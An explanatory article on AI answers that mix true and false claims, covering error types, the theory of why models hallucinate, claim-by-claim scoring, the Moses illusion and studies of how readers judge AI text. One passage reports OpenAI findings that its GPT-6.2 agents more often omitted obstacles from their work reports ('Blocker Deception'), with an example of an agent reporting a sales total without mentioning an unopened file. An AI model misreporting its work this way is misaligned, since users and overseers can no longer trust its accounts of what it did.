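# Partly true AI answers: why users find them hard to check, and what follows for reliance and harm

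## What a partly true answer is and how a model comes to write one

A partly true answer is an AI model's answer that mixes true and false claims, or that arranges true claims in a misleading way. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write such answers on subjects from medicine to case law. Most of the claims in these answers are true, but the false ones are written just as fluently and confidently, so a reader with no other source cannot tell which claims are false.

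The following answer is invented, but a chatbot might well return something like it when someone asks what ibuprofen is:

> Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug that relieves pain and lowers fever. It blocks enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins. Stewart Adams and colleagues at the British company Boots developed it in the 1960s, and British pharmacies began selling it without a prescription in 1969. It can irritate the stomach.

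Those four sentences hold eight claims:

1. Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug.
2. It relieves pain.
3. It lowers fever.
4. It blocks enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins.
5. Stewart Adams and colleagues at Boots developed it.
6. They did so in the 1960s.
7. British pharmacies began selling it without a prescription in 1969.
8. It can irritate the stomach.

Claim 7 is false because it matches a real year in ibuprofen's history to the wrong event. British doctors could prescribe the drug from 1969, but pharmacies could not sell it without a prescription until 1983.

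A *claim* here is the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can judge true or false by itself. *Checking* a claim means comparing it with evidence other than the answer itself, such as a regulator's archive. Rereading the answer to see whether it sounds right does not count. Suppose a student writing an essay on British pharmacies gets the answer above, looks up claims 2 and 5, finds both correct and accepts the other six as a result. The student has made a *spot check* and accepted an answer that contains an error.

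*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an AI answer or adopting it as one's own. *Trust* is an attitude, and a person in a hurry may rely on an answer without trusting it much. Copying the 1969 date into the essay is *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong answer. Rejecting the correct statement about Boots would be *underreliance*. A student has *calibrated trust* when their confidence in an answer matches its chance of being right. A *surface cue* is a feature of the text, such as fluency, length or tone, that readers take as a sign of accuracy. *Citation support* means that a cited source says what the answer uses it to show.

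### Five kinds of blend

The 1969 date is a wrong detail among right ones, and errors like it tend to be close to the truth. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) includes examples from Perplexity AI, which combines a search engine with a language model. One answer described the baseball player Eric Hacker as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. Another gave November 2023, instead of November 2020, as when the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen.

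An answer can also get its facts right and draw a wrong inference from them. Infections often cause fever, and ibuprofen lowers fever, but it does not follow that ibuprofen clears the infection. In an example from Min and colleagues, Wikipedia's article on the British politician William Waldegrave mentions that his father's title first went to an ambassador whose grandfather was King James II. Perplexity AI's answer named the king, who died in 1701, as the grandfather of Waldegrave himself, who was born in 1946.

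An answer can also make a correct claim but cite a false source for it. A chatbot might correctly state that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, but cite a journal article that does not exist or that concerns a different drug. Readers who look up the claim elsewhere will find it confirmed, but the citation is useless to a lawyer or researcher who needs the source.

A true account may omit something decisive. An answer that lists only heartburn and nausea as side effects of ibuprofen contains no false claim but leaves out stomach bleeding. OpenAI measured similar omissions in AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer and then report what they did. In November 2026 the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, the new models more often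 failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The safety document for the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes the finding in its opening highlights and has a page on the subject titled "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026) goes through each of the highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

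An omission of this kind is hard to catch because the reader may have no false statement to find. For example, an agent that has to add up the sales of twelve shops may be unable to open one shop's file. If it tells the manager, "I added up the sales files, and they come to £4.1 million", that may be accurate about the eleven files it did open. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

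The remaining kind of partly true answer is general advice that is right for most people but wrong for the person who asked. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for an adult with a sore back, but doctors tell women in late pregnancy not to take it. Checking each claim against a reference book will not reveal this kind of error, because the problem is that the advice doesn't suit the reader. If a user doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the model cannot take it into account, though it could ask.

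### Why the errors are mixed in

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that false statements originate in pretraining and persist partly because of how models are usually graded afterwards.

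In their lead example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date from its training text cannot work it out. Models rarely misspell words, by contrast, because spelling follows patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. An algorithm given millions of labelled pictures can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels are the animals' birthdays, no algorithm will predict them accurately.

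The mathematical argument compares writing statements with judging them. In what Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem, the task is to tell true statements from false ones. Half the items are true statements from the training text, and half are picked at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can be used for this task because it assigns a probability to every string of text. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability greater than one divided by the number of plausible false statements, and as an "error" otherwise.

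The test can go wrong in two ways, and each has a consequence for what the model writes. If a false statement passes as valid, then the model gives it a fairly high probability and will write it fairly often. If a true statement fails, the model gives that statement less than its share of probability. In a model whose probabilities are roughly right overall, the missing share must have gone somewhere, and most of it has gone to falsehoods. Poor judging therefore implies poor writing:

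error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of erroneous ones. For a birthday, there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the fraction is about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that one threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

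The theory gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that had appeared only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. When many facts appear only once, many others don't appear at all. The precise theorem subtracts correction terms, which are larger when there is less training data. For a well-calibrated model, they lower the 20% minimum by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and by about 2 with a hundred million.

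This explains why an answer can mix true and false statements. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. An answer about ibuprofen likewise draws on facts that many pages repeat, such as that it relieves pain, and on a few that hardly any page mentions, such as the year it was first sold without a prescription. The model generates both kinds of statement by the same process, and nothing in that process requires it to word the poorly supported ones differently.

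Errors also have causes other than rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though there is only one. Models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model, spelled the word out step by step and got the right answer. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and make mistakes on questions unlike anything in it. The theorems assume error-free training text, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their lower bounds.

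Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but it only partly does so. Kalai and colleagues think the scoring of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that abstains has none, so abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this scoring.

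OpenAI's companion article shows how grading by accuracy alone affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the instructions to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t at 0.5, a mistake loses one point, and the older model would score −51 and the newer one −4. Neither model was tested under that rule, and a model that abstained on everything would have beaten both with a zero. When the newer model did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than right.

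The part of the argument about pretraining is a proof, while the part about grading is a claim about incentives, supported by a survey of benchmarks. The survey did not test whether changing the scoring would change how models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Training on human approval adds other pressures.

### Counting errors claim by claim

Kalai and colleagues' theory classes any answer with one or more plausible falsehoods as an error, so the ibuprofen answer would count the same as one in which all eight claims were false. Min and colleagues designed FActScore in 2023 to tell such answers apart, and claim-by-claim scoring of long AI answers largely derives from it.

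The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure, and asked three AI systems for a biography of each. Annotators split every biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. Other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over its answers, excluding refusals. By this method the ibuprofen answer would get seven out of eight, or 87.5%.

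| 2023 system | Could search the web | Claims per answer | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | No | 26 | 42.5% | 43% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | No | 35 | 58.3% | 32% | 10% |
| Perplexity AI | Yes | 41 | 71.5% | 12% | 16% |

All three systems are long out of date, so these percentages should not be read as the error rates of current models, but the pattern within the answers is still informative. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 claims each, and 40% of them mixed supported claims with unsupported ones, so a reader checking sentence by sentence would often have had to accept part of a sentence and reject the rest. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest, which fits the account that Kalai and colleagues later gave. Perplexity AI's score also dropped steeply for obscure people,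 even though it used web search.

Claims near the end of an answer were wrong more often than claims near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies start with widely repeated facts, such as nationality and profession, and because an early error can lead to others. Some of the "irrelevant" claims arise in the second way, by elaborating on an earlier unsupported statement. For example, an answer might go on to describe a prize that the person never won.

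A score of this kind depends on its reference source. "Not supported" means that Wikipedia does not back the claim, which may still be true. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims, they found that annotators had mislabelled three, five were matters of opinion, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Such noise hardly matters when error rates are 30 or 40%, but it matters much more once a model's real error rate is down to a few per cent.

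The method also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong year of sale lowers the score as much as a wrong dose. It measures only precision, the share of the answer's claims that are right, and ignores what the answer leaves out. The agent with eleven of the twelve sales files could therefore get full marks, and so could the advice to the pregnant woman. Of the five blends, claim-by-claim scoring is well suited to the wrong detail, and it will catch a wrong inference if the conclusion appears as a claim of its own. It misses a false source unless someone checks the citations separately.

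### The dispute over "hallucination"

Most researchers who study these errors call them hallucinations, but they disagree on what the word covers. Here it means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, without signalling doubt. Other definitions are wider. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict material that the user supplied, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. If a summary says the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it, the hallucination is intrinsic. In Cossio's account, the intrinsic kind can also include leaving out a crucial detail of a document. In a framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact is whatever the source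 of the training documents could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Whether every language model must hallucinate depends on how hallucination is defined. Cossio reports a proof that they all must, because for any computable model one can construct a set of questions and correct answers on which it fails at least once. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, did sums with a calculator and otherwise returned "I don't know". They can both be right, because the proof allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a failure, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat it as a valid response. The difference matters to readers because "I don't know" doesn't mislead them.

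In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose reserving "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose wording expresses no uncertainty, whatever goes on inside the model. A wrong answer that begins "I am not sure, but" gives the reader a reason to check that a flat assertion does not. They audited 91 papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed from these papers, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be distinguished, and four reported having done so in their own work.

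The mix-up affects error detection. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged openly uncertain responses more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well by catching the mistakes that readers were most likely to catch anyway.

Kim and colleagues further divide confident errors by asking the same question in other words. If some paraphrase, instruction or change of settings brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, meaning the model contained the information. If every version fails and none produces an expression of doubt, they call the error a confabulation, and fixing it probably takes outside information or retraining. About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. The labels describe a model's behavior across many attempts, but a user normally sees only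 one. If a model is wrong under every wording but hedges under one, they label the question expressed uncertainty, even though a user who typed the original wording got a confident falsehood.

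## Why a false claim is hard to notice among true ones

People can read a false claim, know the correct fact and still not notice the error. The best-known demonstration is a question that the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson studied in 1981: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even if they know that the Ark in the Bible was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The question resembles a partly true answer because only one name in it is wrong.

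### The Moses illusion

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review the early research and add four experiments. Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, then asked four questions that each contained a wrong detail, such as Moses in place of Noah. Participants answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, despite having the relevant knowledge. This failure is called the Moses illusion. A second study put the name first, in a statement to mark true or false ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"), and the rate fell to 26.5%. When "Nixon" replaced "Moses", the illusion disappeared.

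People might answer a distorted question out of politeness or because they don't bother to read it closely. To test these explanations, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave more than 900 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, half of them distorted. Every question included the option that it could not be answered, so nobody had to accept a distortion. Participants still missed between 39% and 53% of the distortions, depending on the experiment. One experiment ended with a knowledge test, with questions such as who took the animals onto the Ark. When the researchers counted only the questions for which a participant knew the right name, the rate hardly changed, from 54% to 52%.

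Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They missed an average of 8.05 of the 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.58 for participants with no money at stake.

The usual explanation is that readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept a good enough match. Lynne Reder's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University attributes the error to the rest of the question, which brings the expected story to mind so strongly that readers miss the mismatch. The article *The Moses illusion* describes a two-step version of this account by Park and Reder, in which a reader first registers that something may not fit and only then inspects the wording carefully. In the Old Testament, God gives both Moses and Noah commands involving water, so "Moses" fits well enough to get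 past the first step, while "Nixon" does not.

Readers can miss the false date in the ibuprofen answer, 1969 for the first sales without a prescription, in the same way. According to the same sentence, a British company developed the drug in the 1960s, and 1969 fits with that. If the answer had given 1869, the conflict with the 1960s would probably have made readers look again. Most people don't know the right year, so they can't recognize the error from memory, but the Moses experiments suggest that some who do know it would miss the error too.

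Readers can miss an error even when they have read the wrong word. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of these experiments, including two by Reder and Kusbit in which people read questions one word at a time. When participants missed an error, they had spent longer on the wrong word than on the other content words. In other experiments by Reder and Kusbit, studying the relevant facts beforehand made people answer much faster, but they still missed 31% of the errors, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied.

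### How the surrounding text hides an error

People are much more likely to notice an error when the sentence emphasises it. In a French-language experiment in Büttner's table, Brédart and Modolo used sentences of the form "It was Moses who...", which draw attention to the wrong name, and people missed 9% of the errors. They missed 34% when the same construction emphasised another word. Baker and Wagner asked people to underline anything false in short paragraphs, which are closer to a chatbot's answer. Readers caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but 69% of those in subordinate clauses. A wrong date would therefore be harder to catch in a sentence that begins "Boots, which started selling ibuprofen without a prescription in 1969, ..." than in a sentence about the date itself.

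The topic can also make an error harder to notice. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. When the story involved a plane crash, 26% to 46% noticed that survivors do not need burying, depending on the wording. When it involved a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% noticed, presumably because people associate plane crashes with many deaths, which makes a question about burial seem natural.

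Barton and Sanford also varied the information that came before the question. About 76% of people noticed the problem in the basic version or when the extra details were irrelevant, but only 49% did when the details were relevant to where to bury someone. This is the most direct evidence in the table that relevant surrounding information can hide an error. The effect was smaller when Hannon and Daneman compared single sentences with strong and weak context. Strong context lowered the share of correct responses by only three or four percentage points.

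McLennan (2023) found in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims* that a familiar element does not always make a claim more believable. In three experiments, participants read trivia claims and later judged whether a second set were true or false. Some of these were exact repeats, some were new, and some combined a familiar part with a new one. For example, a person who had read that the Nile flows northwards might later read that the Nile is the longest river in Asia.

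People were more likely to call a claim true if they had seen all of it before, by 25 percentage points after ten minutes and 15 points after almost three days. They were no more likely to call a claim true if only one part was familiar than if the whole claim was new. McLennan suggests that a claim feels true when its parts are connected in memory, and that attaching a familiar name to an unrelated statement does not create that connection. This is consistent with the Moses illusion, in which people overlook a wrong name that belongs to the same body of stories as the right one. However, McLennan tested single claims, so the experiments do not show how several true sentences affect belief in a false one that follows them.

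A reader's purpose also affects how many errors they report. Kamas, Reder and Ayers asked one group only to look for distorted questions and another to answer the questions as well. The first group responded correctly to 62% of the distorted questions and the second to 40%. Büttner notes that part of this difference probably came from the first group being readier to report an error, rather than better at telling errors from correct text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help is usually in the second group's position, since they want to use the answer as well as judge it.

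### Small and large fabrications in AI answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested how well readers recognise false AI answers when the errors are small or large. They analysed responses from 419 people in the United States. Each person saw 18 questions with answers two or three sentences long, of which six were genuine, six contained minor fabrications and six contained major ones. Different participants saw different versions of the same answers, so all three kinds covered the same topics. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the texts, and the researchers checked the genuine answers against other sources.

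One answer, evidently about Napoleon because it mentioned the nickname "Little Corporal", gave his height as 1.69 metres, slightly below average. In the version with minor fabrications, he was 1.63 metres tall and notably shorter than other men of his era. In the version with major fabrications, he was 2.18 metres tall and towered over them.

Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", with "unsure" in the middle. Nahar and colleagues counted the top two ratings as correct for genuine answers, the bottom two as correct for fabrications, and "unsure" as incorrect for both. With two of five options correct, someone choosing at random would be right 40% of the time. Participants recognised 72% of the genuine answers, 53% of the major fabrications and 29% of the minor ones.

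For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that the responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The table shows the distribution of ratings with and without the warning.

| Kind of answer | Warning | Rated accurate | Unsure | Rated inaccurate | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 72% | 19% | 9% | 4.0 |
| Genuine | Yes | 72% | 20% | 8% | 4.0 |
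| Minor fabrications | No | 50% | 25% | 25% | 3.3 |
| Minor fabrications | Yes | 46% | 22% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Major fabrications | No | 27% | 24% | 48% | 2.6 |
| Major fabrications | Yes | 23% | 20% | 57% | 2.3 |

The warning raised recognition of minor fabrications from 25% to 32% and of major ones from 48% to 57%. People's ratings of genuine answers stayed the same, so the warning did not make them suspicious of everything. But people who had seen it still rated 46% of the answers with minor fabrications as accurate. The same warning appeared beside every answer, so it did not help them find which claim was false.

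The scoring partly explains why the result for minor fabrications looks worse than guessing. A participant who rated everything "somewhat accurate" would get full marks on the genuine answers and none on the fabrications. People who lean towards accepting what they read will therefore score below 40% on false answers, even if they can tell them apart from true ones to some extent. Across both groups, participants rated 72% of genuine answers as accurate, compared with 48% of those with minor fabrications and 25% of those with major ones. Their average accuracy ratings were also highest for genuine answers and lowest for those with major fabrications.

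It may also be unfair to count "somewhat accurate" as a miss. An answer with seven true claims and one false one is somewhat accurate, so a reader who found the error might well choose that rating, and would be scored the same as a reader who noticed nothing. Whether this is fair depends on the answer. In one example, the colour was changed from white to a pale violet hue. If the question was about the colour, "somewhat accurate" is too generous. The rating is easier to defend when the error is a height that is six centimetres out.

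A reader can also make the opposite mistake and distrust an answer without having found the false part. Nahar and colleagues asked for a verdict on the whole answer, whereas Baker and Wagner had asked people to mark what was wrong. Nahar and colleagues also chose not to ask whether participants already knew the answers, since the question might have put them on their guard. Some of the misses must therefore come from people who didn't know Napoleon's height. The Moses illusion concerns people who do know the fact, so the two lines of research measure different failures. Chatbot users are prone to both, but lack of knowledge is probably the more frequent problem, since people tend to ask about things they don't know.

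Before rating accuracy, participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. They liked 71% of the genuine answers, 52% of those with minor fabrications and 34% of those with major ones. The warning led people to dislike more of the fabrications but had no significant effect on likes or shares. Companies use such votes to improve their models, so likes for a slightly false answer could reinforce the error.

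GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment measured readers, and there is no obvious reason why people would now be better at spotting a wrong height. A bigger limitation is that Nahar and colleagues varied how serious the fabrications were but did not control how many claims in each answer were false. The minor version of the Napoleon answer changed his height and the comparison with other men, and added that his nickname came from his small stature. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varied the share of false claims within one AI answer. Such an experiment could give people answers of equal length with one, three or six false claims out of eight, and ask them to mark the false ones. It would show whether a given error is harder to find when the answer contains seven true claims than when it contains two.

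### Partly false news and social media posts

Misinformation researchers have compared partly false texts with wholly false ones more directly. People wrote the messages in these studies, and readers may have different expectations of a chatbot.

In July 2020, 1,490 people in Germany took part in an experiment with news articles about COVID-19. One article described refugees arriving by bus in Mannheim, and the other discussed whether runners spread the virus. Each participant read both articles in an accurate, a partly false or a wholly false version. In the accurate Mannheim article, the authorities had imposed strict distancing measures and the refugees followed them. In the partly false version, the main story was the same but the refugees stood too close together. In the wholly false version, they held illegal parties.

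Participants found the partly false articles less credible than the accurate ones but more credible than the wholly false ones. For the article about refugees, they agreed with the partly false version about as much as with the accurate one. Participants whose existing opinions matched the false articles tended to find them more credible.

Some participants then read a fact-check, which made both kinds of false article seem less accurate, especially the wholly false ones. It also modestly reduced agreement with the claims in the wholly false articles but had no measurable effect on agreement with those in the partly false ones, so a person could accept that an article contained errors and still hold the opinion it supported.

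These results are ambiguous in the same way as the "somewhat accurate" ratings, because a partly false article contains more truth and arguably deserves a better score. The versions also differed in more than the amount of falsehood. Readers may have rejected the claim about an illegal party because it is a more extreme accusation than standing too close. Fair scoring doesn't explain the finding on corrections as easily, because people agreed just as much after a fact-check corrected the error.

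The order of true and false statements may matter too. *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (2022) reports two experiments at the University of Cincinnati with invented social media posts. Each post joined two statements with "therefore", and each statement could be true or false. For example, one post gave the true premise that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and concluded that sustainability means choosing the environment over people. The researchers also reversed the order, so each statement appeared in both positions.

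In the first experiment, 287 people rated how truthful and honest a post was. Posts that opened with a true statement got higher ratings than posts that opened with a false one, and whether the second statement was true made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and readers more inclined to agree. They then showed people the post again with a note pointing out its flaws. Ratings fell for every kind of post, but those with a true opening were still rated higher.

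The second experiment tested 425 participants with claims about genetically modified crops. This time, the order of the statements affected first-reading ratings only among people who scored low on "bullshit receptivity", a measure of how readily someone finds meaningless sentences profound. Everyone else rated the four kinds of post about equally. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that sceptical readers judge the opening statement and stick to that judgement, while less sceptical readers accept both true and false openings.

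People rated whole posts, so the ratings do not show that they believed the false statement itself. If the effect extends to AI answers, it would be unhelpful to readers, because Min and colleagues found that errors in AI-written biographies were more common towards the end, so readers tend to see the true statements first.

### Errors that readers never report

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of 27 people to look for signs of missed errors. Each participant looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and judged whether the two matched. An AI model had written the sentences, and half contained an error, such as a wrong number of objects. Participants judged 84% of the 120 sentences correctly.

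When people caught a false word, their brain responses differed from those to true words within about a tenth of a second, and again at several later stages. When they missed one, the researchers found no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell recordings for false words from those for true words, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The best classifier scored 0.94 on caught errors when trained and tested on the same person's recordings, and 0.53 on missed errors.

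This fits the two-step account of the Moses illusion, in which readers never look more closely at an error that seems to match. The evidence is less clear for the stage around 400 milliseconds, when the brain works out how a word's meaning fits its context. At that stage, brain responses to missed errors did not differ significantly from responses to either true words or caught errors. Zhu and colleagues think readers may register some conflict without becoming aware of it.

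The accuracy figures imply that a typical participant missed only about seven false sentences, which is a small number to average over, and the study could not have detected a small difference. Participants also compared single sentences with a picture they had just seen. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent wording and a coherent context keep an error from standing out, but they did not vary the wording or the context.

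If missed errors leave so little trace, asking people about the AI errors they have met will give a skewed picture. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students at one university. In 87 comments about kinds of error, the most common complaint was wrong or non-existent sources, which made up nearly a quarter. Fabricated information came second. One student had asked for a scientist's biography and received a detailed account with dates, education and achievements, but looked online and found that some of these were wrong or invented.

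Shoufan and Esmaeil think these errors dominate because they are easy to check. A search will usually show whether a journal article exists, but seeing a flaw in an argument takes expertise. This is their inference. They did not examine the answers the students had received, so invented sources may simply have been common. They support it with a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, in which medical trainees detected AI errors with 55% accuracy overall and 44% in complex cases. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of a small group of specialists, similarly concludes that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors.

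The students' ways of detecting errors would also catch some errors more easily than others. Slightly more than half of their comments about detection described judging an answer by how it seemed, most often by whether it was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. An error that fits with the rest of the answer shows none of these signs. The remaining 46% described checking the answer. Of these, 70% involved using another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, or running the code. The other 30% involved going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was.

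## How fluency, confidence and length mislead readers about accuracy

Students who judge an AI answer by surface cues are using a method that often works with human writers. Someone who names the chemist behind ibuprofen and the year pharmacies began selling it has probably looked both up, since inventing them takes effort and risks embarrassment. Someone who is guessing tends to be vague or to add "I think".

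A cue is informative only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose people give an exact year 80% of the time when they know it and 20% of the time when they don't. People who know are four times as likely to give an exact year, so a reader has good reason to find one reassuring. If a chatbot gives an exact year 95% of the time in both cases, a reader can't use the exactness to judge whether the year is right. Language models can come close to this because they generate guesses and well-supported claims by the same process.

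Something similar seems to have happened with scientific papers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a study by De Vaan and colleagues that compared the complexity of the language in manuscripts with whether peer-reviewed journals later published them. Before language models, the manuscripts with the most complex language were the most likely to be published, but afterwards complexity no longer correlated with publication. Publication is only a rough measure of quality, but the change is what one would expect if elaborate prose had become easy to produce.

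### The model's confidence and the reader's

The probabilities inside a language model contain some information about which of its answers are right, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information reaches users. They used multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini.

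For an exam question, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option, relative to the other three. For a trivia question, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people rated 40 answers each.

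Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps between the model and its readers. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely their confidence matches accuracy. When the match is good, answers rated 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how consistently right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

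calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share correct|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. For example, a reader rates twenty answers. She gives ten of them a 90% chance of being right, and six are right. She gives the other ten a 60% chance, and five are right. Her calibration error is ½ × |0.9 − 0.6| + ½ × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

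The discrimination score is the chance that a reader was more confident in a randomly picked right answer than in a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The reader above scores 0.55. A second reader who gave all twenty answers a 55% chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero, because eleven of the twenty were right. But since he was equally confident in every answer, his discrimination score would be only 0.5, and his confidence would not help him decide which answers to check.

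| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination: model | Discrimination: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the two older models, readers' calibration errors were at least about twice the models' own, mostly because readers were overconfident. The calibration gap for GPT-4o was small, partly because the formula ignores the direction of an error and GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident about its trivia answers.

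The choice of questions probably makes readers look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a full range of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 they came from. A reader with an accurate idea of how the model does on ordinary trivia would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions.

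This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because adding ten points to every rating would not change the discrimination score. Readers scored about 0.6 with all three models, only slightly better than guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam subject were no better calibrated than the rest, and their discrimination scores did not reliably differ.

### Longer explanations and stated certainty

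In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. They prompted the models to express one of three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"), regardless of their actual confidence, and to do so at each of three lengths. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

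In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations had different effects on confidence than if they had the same effect, and the evidence for a difference between short explanations and none was stronger still. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The researchers conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

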